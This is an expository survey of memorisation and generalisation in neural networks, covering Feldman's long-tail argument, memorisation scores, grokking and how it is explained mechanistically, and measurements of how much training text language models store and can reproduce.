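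Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures and ten possible labels. Of these pictures, 9,000 come from 1,000 common kinds, and each of the other 1,000 is the only example of its kind. Half of the once-seen kinds are moderately rare, each making up one in 10,000 of all pictures in the source. The other half are freaks, each making up one in a million. Together they account for about 5% of new pictures. Another 10% of new pictures belong to kinds that the training set missed, and 85% belong to the common kinds. (The common kinds have a larger share of the training set because a sample over-represents the kinds that happen to turn up in it.)

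Two learners label every common kind of picture correctly and guess on kinds they have never seen. When a kind appears only once in training, the first learner stores that picture's label and applies it to similar pictures. The second ignores the picture and guesses the labels of similar ones, so it is right about them one time in ten.

| Learner | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new pictures | Gap |
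|---|---|---|---|
| Stores once-seen pictures | 100% | 91.0% | 9.0 points |
| Ignores them | 91.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 points |

The learner that memorises has twice the generalisation gap but is still more accurate. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the 500 moderately rare kinds. It would do almost as well if it stored only those, but it cannot tell them apart from the freaks, which also appeared exactly once each.

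The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If most labels are right, the label on the only picture of its kind is the best available guess for that kind, so a model does best to store all such labels, including the few wrong ones. Storing a wrong label on a common kind of picture doesn't help, because the model can learn the right label from the other examples.

Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not fitting once-seen cases. If $\text{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any learner could achieve, then a learner $A$ satisfies

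$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of once-seen training cases that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once among the $n$ training cases. A kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with a probability proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, and weighting the possible frequencies by this probability gives

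$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

In the example, $\tau_1$ is the average of one in 10,000 and one in a million, or $0.505/n$. The second learner gets 900 once-seen pictures wrong, so it loses $900 \times 0.505/10{,}000$, or about 4.5 points of accuracy, as in the table. If all the once-seen kinds had been one-in-a-million freaks, it would have lost only 0.09 points. The argument therefore holds only if many kinds have a frequency near $1/n$.

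Feldman also works through a standard long-tailed problem, with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 training cases and frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the training cases are the only example of their kind. A learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when even the best learner has an error rate of about 15%.

These results assume that storing one example helps with others of its kind. This is plausible for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and Feldman shows that it also holds for some linear classifiers if the kinds are distinct enough. It is a reasonable guess for deep networks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such proofs apply to typical datasets.

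### Measuring dependence on one example

To say what a learner has memorised, Feldman compares training with and without a given case. For case $i$ in a training set $S$, the score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid f \text{ trained on } S] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid f \text{ trained on } S \text{ without case } i]$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Feldman calls this measure "label memorisation". *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) makes the same kind of comparison for text, under the clearer name "counterfactual memorisation".

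Suppose 99% of networks trained with a clear photograph of a bee label it correctly, and so do 98% of networks trained without it. The photograph's score is 0.01, because networks can learn to label it from other photographs of bees. If the bee is instead a speck on a large flower, 95% of networks trained with the photograph might label it correctly, but only 10% of those trained without it. Its score is then 0.85. A picture of a wolf labelled "bee" could score just as high, so the score cannot separate useful rare cases from labelling mistakes.

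The average score for dependence on single cases equals the expected generalisation gap. The small Inception network's gap on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests an average of about 0.14, but it doesn't show how the individual scores are spread.

Calculating the scores directly would mean retraining many times without each case. Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that this would take millions of training runs for 50,000 cases. They instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training set. Each picture was in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from that of about 1,200. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that picture estimates its score with a standard error below 0.02, and the same 4,000 networks can be used for every picture. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks.

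Pictures with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures scored above 0.25, and in ImageNet about 32% scored at least 0.3.

Feldman's theory also predicts that individual memorised training pictures help the network classify particular test pictures. Feldman and Zhang measured this influence in the same way, as the accuracy on a test picture when a given training picture is included in training minus the accuracy when it is left out. They then looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture's memorisation score was at least 0.25 and its influence on the test picture was at least 0.15.

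| Dataset | Pairs found | Test pictures affected | Affected by only one training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

The low numbers for MNIST fit the theory, since handwritten digits vary little and each has thousands of examples.

### The size of the benefit

When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet pictures with the highest memorisation scores and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised pictures contributed more to accuracy than average, but the difference was under one point for some 400,000 pictures. This test measures the benefit of having the pictures, which is not quite the benefit of memorising them, because a network may also learn general features from an unusual picture.

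The influential pairs are better evidence. Removing the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test pictures in those pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. This pattern is hard to explain if the removed pictures mainly taught the network general features.

Part of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. A network that recognises a second shot of the same scene gains test accuracy without becoming much more useful. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes.

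Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the data. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested Feldman's theory on language tasks, and its results support the view that memorisation can help. The memorisation penalty that Becker and colleagues tested also lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 but raised it on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain disappeared in a control run that reshuffled the random labels in every pass, so that the penalty no longer acted on memorisation.

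That gain is evidence against the idea that more memorisation is always better, but it does not refute Feldman. The penalty acted only on the last layer, so memorisation could continue in earlier ones. When Becker and colleagues penalised all the layers, test accuracy did not improve. On a version of ImageNet with very few pictures in some classes, networks with the penalty could no longer recognise those classes.

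Arpit and colleagues had also seemed to show that memorisation was unnecessary, because regularisation made random labels harder to fit without greatly reducing accuracy on real data. Feldman replies that most of their regularised networks still fitted the real training set almost perfectly but reached a test accuracy of at most 78%. Such a large gap means the networks were still memorising many real labels.

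Training methods that protect privacy provide another test, because they strictly limit the effect of any single training example. Feldman cites networks that scored 82.7% on photographs of house numbers when trained with such a method and 92.8% without it. These methods also add noise, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy. But the drop tends to be larger for groups with few examples, as we would expect from the long-tail argument. A company that compresses a model or trains it privately should check its accuracy on small groups separately.

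*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument to new combinations of rare features, suggesting that memorising the features separately might help a network handle examples that combine them.

### Where the score misleads

The score can miss memorisation when the training set contains near-duplicates. Suppose it holds two copies of the photograph with the speck-sized bee. If we leave out one copy, the network can still learn the label from the other, so the true score is close to zero even though the network has stored the picture. The subset method would give a higher score, because each subset that omits one copy has a 30% chance of omitting the other too. The score would be about $0.3 \times 0.85 \approx 0.26$ for two copies and 0.08 for three. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* found near-duplicate web texts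 among its low-scoring examples for this reason. A low score therefore shows that a network does not depend on one copy, but not that it works by a rule. Measures that check what text a model can reproduce do not have this problem.

The score also describes a training procedure and a dataset, not a particular trained network. Feldman and Zhang found that different architectures mostly memorised the same CIFAR-100 pictures, and that the differences tracked the architectures' accuracy. The scores depend much more on which stage of training the tester repeats. As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all the pictures, kept its features and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 pictures scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining, because the fixed features had already been trained on the pictures left out of each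 subset.

Even the subset method needs hundreds or thousands of training runs (the language study trained 400 models), which rules it out for the largest models. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which examines image networks in scientific fields, saves computing power by estimating scores only for the hardest 5% of training cases and assuming that the rest matter little. On ImageNet, about a third of pictures scored 0.3 or more, so a 5% cut-off would miss most of the memorised ones.

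### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Feldman argues that storing a case is useful because similar cases will come up. Storing a case can also preserve the network's accuracy on other cases. Infinite Faculty gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A network that adjusted its general representation of birds to fit penguins might do worse on other birds, so storing penguins separately could be better. Some facts, such as the name of a capital city, are worth storing simply because people will ask for them again.

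Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out when a network can both learn a rule and store such facts. Each input $x$ in their model is a list of $d$ random numbers. Its label follows the rule $\text{sign}(w_\star \cdot x)$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $w_\star$ is a hidden direction. Otherwise the label is a coin flip, which makes it a fact. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts, so during training they are the same as noise. The setup differs from learning with noisy labels only in the test, which measures whether the network applies the rule to new inputs and recalls the stored labels of the facts.

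A linear classifier has to trade off learning the rule against memorising the facts. If it learns $w_\star$ exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong, because their labels don't depend on the rule. To fit more facts, its weights must move away from $w_\star$.

A network with many spare features can avoid much of this conflict. Farné and colleagues analyse kernel regression, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network with fixed random features. Its predictions depend on a measure of similarity between inputs, for which they use

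$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the overlap between two inputs. An input's overlap with itself is 1, but with $d = 10{,}000$ its overlap with another random input is only about 0.01, and $\rho^2$ is then about 0.0001. The first term is still large enough to add up over thousands of cases that follow the rule. The second is negligible except between an input and itself, so the network can use it to store one label with almost no effect on other inputs. It plays the same part as the weak features in the earlier regression example.

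The sizes of the two terms decide how well the network does both jobs. For squared error, accuracy on the rule is highest when the penalty on large weights, $\lambda$, satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda + \mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

If $\mu_\star^2$ is already too large for this, the best penalty is zero. For learning the rule, $\mu_\star^2$ has the same effect as the penalty, since both keep the first term from fitting individual labels. But a penalty leaves the facts partly unfitted, while the second term stores them. If 10% of labels are facts, $\mu_\star^2$ and the penalty should add up to about $0.94\mu_1^2$. A network whose $\mu_\star^2$ has exactly this value needs no penalty. It recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any network in this family can.

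Standard networks are not tuned this way. For random features with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, $\mu_\star^2$ is about $0.36\mu_1^2$. Such a network needs a penalty to learn the rule best, but with that penalty it misses some facts. If $\mu_\star^2$ is too large, the network recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. Doing both well therefore requires spare capacity in the right proportion. The best $\mu_\star^2$ rises with the proportion of facts, and is about $1.45\mu_1^2$ when facts make up 20% of labels.

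Storing the facts may slow learning. As the data grow, these networks' error on the rule falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. The best possible learner of the rule would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues proved the slower rate for squared error and found numerical evidence for it with another common loss. They leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and also store the facts. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* analyses the same type of learner on a different task, in which it must infer relations between items and remember one exception.

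The theory does not cover networks that learn their features, as real ones do, so Farné and colleagues also ran an experiment on CIFAR-10. They kept consistent labels for cats and dogs, which served as the rule to learn, and gave random labels to 1,228 pictures of cars, which served as the facts to memorise. With random features, the model failed to recall many of the car labels when its settings were the best ones for telling new cats from dogs. With features learned by a four-layer network, the model recalled every car label even at the best settings for cats and dogs.

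This suggests that training can find a good division of capacity by itself. But the experiment is easier than the theoretical problem because all the facts are about pictures of cars, so the network can tell from a picture's appearance whether the rule applies. In the theory, as with irregular verbs, the exceptions look like the cases that follow the rule. A harder version of the experiment would give random labels to some of the cats and dogs.

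## From 2021: grokking, when a network passes from recall to a rule

Farné and colleagues' networks learned a rule and stored its exceptions at the same time, but on some small tasks a network first stores its training cases and only much later, with no new data, starts to follow a rule. Researchers at OpenAI noticed this in 2021 and named it grokking. The tasks are simple enough that researchers can look for the rule inside the network instead of inferring it from test scores.

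### The delay

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Accuracy on this half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly rose before 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

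The delay grows quickly as the training set shrinks. For a table of permutations of five objects, when training used 25–30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For some tables, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network had only memorised the training entries by the end of training, even when they made up 95% of the table.

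### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They worked out from its weights that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

1. It turns each input into waves, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for the first number and the same for $b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.
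2. It combines them with the school formulas for the sum of two angles. If $\alpha$ is the first number's angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ the second's, these are $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$, with angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the score $\cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$. This equals $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

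A twelve-hour clock makes the arithmetic easy. Each hour is 30°, and we want 10 + 5, which is 3. The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.866 for 10 (300°), and −0.866 and 0.5 for 5 (150°). The second step gives

$$\cos: \ 0.5 \times (-0.866) - (-0.866) \times 0.5 = 0, \qquad \sin: \ (-0.866) \times (-0.866) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$$

These are the cosine and sine of 90°, the angle for 3. The score of each answer $c$ is then $\sin(30c°)$, which is 1 for 3, 0.866 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because 450° and 90° are the same angle.

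With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

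Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they kept only the parts of its output scores at these five frequencies, its loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in its hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines, it did worse than guessing. Because the network accepts only 113 numbers, a tester can try every pair and would find any hidden cut-off like that of quus. For the same reason, the network cannot take the number 114 as an input.

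### A jump that hides gradual change

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they could measure how much of it was in place earlier in training, using what they call progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its output, so it measures how well the rule would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove those frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do from stored answers. The table gives both losses over the course of training. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs.

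| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Formation of the rule | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Removal of stored answers | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

So the rule forms over about 8,000 epochs in which training and test loss hardly change. Test performance jumps late because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the stored answers act as noise on pairs outside the training set. Suppose this noise adds 3 to a wrong answer's score, while the rule raises the right answer's score relative to the wrong one by 1 every 2,000 epochs. The network would get that pair wrong for 6,000 epochs, even though the rule was strengthening throughout. Weight decay then weakens the stored answers, which makes the jump even sharper.

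A tester who stopped at epoch 9,000 and looked only at test scores would therefore conclude that the network had merely memorised, although it had already learned much of the rule. But the progress measures are not a practical alternative to test scores. They require the key frequencies, which differ from run to run and which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network, and they do not predict when the jump will come.

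### Why the rule wins, and why it takes so long

Once a network gets every training case right, it can still lower its loss by making its scores more extreme, which takes larger weights. Weight decay counters this by shrinking the weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that these two effects together favour whichever method produces a given score with smaller weights, which they call the more efficient method.

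A table needs more weight for each pair it stores, but a rule covers new pairs with no extra weight. As an invented example, if each stored pair needs one unit of weight and the rule needs 1,400 units in total, the table needs less weight than the rule for 1,000 training pairs and more for 3,800. They need the same weight at 1,400 pairs, which is the critical size of the dataset. Above that size, the network learns the table first, because it is quicker to learn, and then gradually shifts weight to the rule.

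To test the premise, Varma and colleagues compared networks trained on random labels, which could only memorise, with networks that relied almost entirely on the rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while the rule-based networks did not.

Their account also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on a small part of it, so the networks saw no new examples. When that part was smaller than a critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the critical size, because weight decay penalises both methods alike. Near the critical size, a network can also end up with a mixture of the two methods. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs,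 at least six finished with middling test accuracy, 83% in one case.

These are unusually good predictions, but the account depends on weight decay, and Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without regularisation. However, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes work in which plain gradient descent was enough to produce grokking, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives the delay in a simple model without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, like the simplicity bias that theorists had already proposed.

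The delay also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

Varma and colleagues leave open why the rule is slower to learn. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, offer an answer for tasks such as combining permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so each input is a list of 120 numbers. Before training, they used the symmetries of the task to calculate that a particular 16-dimensional part of this input space is enough for the rule. Ordinary networks memorised the training set after a median of 390 steps and generalised after 64,050. Networks confined to the 16 dimensions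 generalised after 150 steps, before they had fitted the training set.

Confining a network also leaves it less capacity to memorise, which might account for some of the speed-up. But moving an ordinary network's input weights towards the calculated part during training also made it generalise earlier, while an equally large move towards a random part barely did. This is good evidence that, on these tasks, most of the delay is time spent finding the right features. It is compatible with the efficiency account, which concerns why the rule replaces recall once the network has found it.

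### One task, several algorithms

Another network with the same perfect score may add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs. The transformers with ordinary attention added angles, like the network Nanda and colleagues had studied. Those with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but worked out the answer from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

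On the twelve-hour clock, 10 and 5 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies on a line through the centre at 45°. The midpoints of 1 and 2 and of 9 and 6, which also add up to 3, lie on the same line, so the line identifies the sum. This method fails for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, whose midpoint is the centre itself, so the network uses several circles. With only one circle left, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other.

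Researchers can also overlook a rule because they analyse the network in the wrong terms. Networks that had grokked modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition. For example, every number from 1 to 4 is a power of 2 modulo 5, so a network can multiply 3 by 4 by adding exponents: $2^3 \times 2^2 = 2^5$, which is 2. When researchers order the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain. Failing to find a rule inside a network is therefore weak evidence that it has only stored cases.

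### From token statistics to a symbolic rule

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, November 2026) described a similar change that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. The models read an example such as "fig oak oak", then "sun map", and had to answer "map", because the example's third word repeats its second. If the example was "fig oak fig", the answer was "sun". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and each prompt used a new selection.

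Li and Webb tested whether a model represents the pattern separately from the words. For each pattern, they averaged the model's internal activity at the example's third word. They then ran the model on a new prompt, subtracting the average for that prompt's pattern from its activity and adding the average for the other pattern. The flip rate is how often the model then gave the answer that the other pattern requires.

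Li and Webb measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens but ten patterns instead of two, the flip rate was 95%. When they trained the small-vocabulary models for much longer, the flip rate rose sharply, even though accuracy was already high. They infer that these models first relied on statistics about individual tokens and only later on a symbolic rule.

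A low flip rate alone could mean that a model encodes the pattern in some other form, but a second test makes their reading more plausible. In training, each token appeared in only one of the two roles, and the test swapped the roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a large vocabulary still answered correctly. A plain multilayer perceptron behaved the same way, so variety in the data seems to matter more than the transformer's design.

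These models used no weight decay, but they did use dropout, which also produced grokking in some of Nanda and colleagues' runs. The effect of size was less expected. With 50 tokens, a model with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it was accurate, while one with 86 million had a rate of 0%. The larger model had enough capacity to learn the statistical shortcut, and it learned that first.

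### The search in language models

Grokking experiments typically repeat a small dataset thousands of times, while a language model sees most of its text about once. When Nanda and colleagues gave a network new five-digit sums at every step, training and test loss fell together. When they limited it to 700 sums, test loss fell later than training loss.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low, and measured generalisation by benchmark scores after a little extra training. Different groups of texts reached low loss at different times, and scores on related benchmark questions rose later, with longer delays for harder material, so they found no single jump.

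It is doubtful that this is grokking. Li and colleagues themselves point out that a model can have low loss on a text it has not yet seen. Low loss therefore does not show that the model has stored the text. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the extra training makes it unclear how much of the change came from pretraining.

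Muckatira and colleagues built a closer equivalent of a held-out test. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and checked whether the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". They separated the pairs by whether the key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. For five of the six kinds of grammar that suited the test, accuracy reached 80% on pairs with seen phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on pairs with unseen phrases.

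Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce this lag, but they don't control for word frequency. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a small model would learn sooner anyway. The lag is also small compared with the thousandfold delay in modular division.

Large models also learn many things at once. Varma and colleagues' explanation of a sharp jump requires a quickly learned table and a slowly learned rule, with nothing in between. They expect realistic tasks to involve many methods that differ widely in speed and efficiency. Many small transitions at different times could then add up to a smooth curve, and a model might follow a rule for one kind of question while still relying on recall for another. Restricted loss could distinguish recall from rule-following only where researchers already know the rule, and nobody can write down the rule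 for most of what a language model does.

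## From 2021: how much language models store, and which documents shape their answers

Researchers who study large language models have no known rule to look for, so they have mostly started from the training text. They measure how much of it a model has stored and try to trace the model's answers to particular documents.

### Text that models can reproduce

Verbatim memorisation is plainest when a model continues a training document word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a passage extractable if a model reproduces it exactly when given the text that precedes it in the training data. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, and required the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) to match.

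Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages that could be extracted. Longer prompts also raised this share. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages when given the preceding 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but the share they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies.

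These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. An earlier study of GPT-2 had found only 600 memorised examples in 40 gigabytes of training text, largely because it did not prompt the model with that text. A model's failure to reproduce a document is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored the document.

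Newer models can reproduce much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books ten times more extensively than the researchers' worst-case estimates. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. That study covered only fourteen books, too few to establish a general rate.

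### Predictable text that looks memorised

A model can also reproduce a training passage because the passage is easy to predict. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

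The problem is worse for short passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with passages from entries written after its training data ended. When a match needed only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The lower rate came from a single match, and its text turned out to have been in the training data.

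Comparison with unseen text can also reveal memorisation that a model's normal output would not. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They calculated the model's probability for each 50-token stretch, given the text before it. They then removed quotations of older works from each later book and used the highest remaining probability as the threshold for memorisation.

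For *The Da Vinci Code* the threshold was about $10^{-21}$, which corresponds to an average probability of about 38% per token over 50 tokens ($0.38^{50} \approx 10^{-21}$). Stretches above the threshold covered 68.5% of the book. They still covered 55.6% when the threshold was 100,000 times higher, so the result does not depend on the exact cut-off. Coverage was 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power* and close to zero for *Killer Instinct*, although both were in the training data.

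Most of this stored text would never appear in practice. A stretch with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would appear word for word. So a test of what a model is likely to output can greatly underestimate how much it has stored.

A well-matched unseen text is not always available. Counterfactual memorisation avoids that problem by comparing models trained with and without a passage, but the retraining takes too much compute for large models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a correction that needs only the trained model and a sample of its training text.

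Their example is the sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may complete it correctly just because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. They therefore divide the probability of an ending $s$ after its own beginning $p$ by its average probability after $c$ random beginnings from the training data, $q_1, \dots, q_c$:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

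Suppose two endings each have a probability of 20% after their own beginnings. One averages 5% after random beginnings, so its ratio is 4 and it is probably just a common phrase. The other averages 0.001%, so its ratio is 20,000 and its probability depends heavily on its own beginning. The measure counts a passage as memorised only if both its probability and its ratio exceed set thresholds.

In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that passed the probability threshold failed the ratio test. Short endings that named a person, place or organisation failed most often. Even among 50-token endings from passages that occurred only once in the Pile, about 40% failed. In a small check on 50 passages, the logarithm of the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

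The percentages depend on the threshold for the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues set it at the average for a collection of easily predicted texts, so some of those texts must score above it. The ratio also corrects only for endings that are common everywhere. A model that can add will give "54" a probability near 1 after "23 + 31 =", and "54" seldom follows a random piece of text, so the ratio would be very high even if the model had never seen that sum. A high ratio shows that the ending depends on the beginning, which is true of both recall and calculation.

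### Counting the bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, try to separate calculation from recall by using a second model as a reference for general knowledge. Their method relies on compression. A text to which a model assigns probability $p$ can take up as little as $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. They count a text as memorised to the extent that having the trained model shortens the code further than the reference model can:

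$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\left(p_{\text{model}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the reference model gives a text a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-60}$, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If both models can calculate $2^{100}$, almost none of a training example that states the answer counts as memorised. The measure depends on the quality of the reference model, because any general ability that the trained model has and the reference model lacks will count as memorisation.

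Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of small transformers by training them on data that allowed no generalisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits, each sequence carried 704, and no sequence helped to predict another. As the dataset grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences.

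Across networks with up to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate. Using 32 bits of memory for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might let the networks store more.

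Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, where general patterns do help. While the data fitted within a model's capacity, the model could lower its loss by storing each passage. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and predicted new text better. The loss on new text peaked near the boundary, as in double descent. One explanation is that a model at capacity must use the same stored information for several passages. Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, but it happens as the dataset grows, not late in training on a fixed dataset.

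GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,556,075,200 parameters. At 3.6 bits each, its capacity is

$$1{,}556{,}075{,}200 \times 3.6 \approx 5.6 \text{ billion bits} \approx 700 \text{ megabytes}$$

GPT-2 XL's 40 gigabytes of training text are about 57 times as large as its capacity. Even compressed to a tenth of that size, the text would fill 4 gigabytes, nearly six times the model's capacity. GPT-2 XL therefore cannot have stored all of it, even if it used its parameters for nothing else. More recent models have less capacity relative to their training data. Llama 3 8B could store about 29 billion bits, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token.

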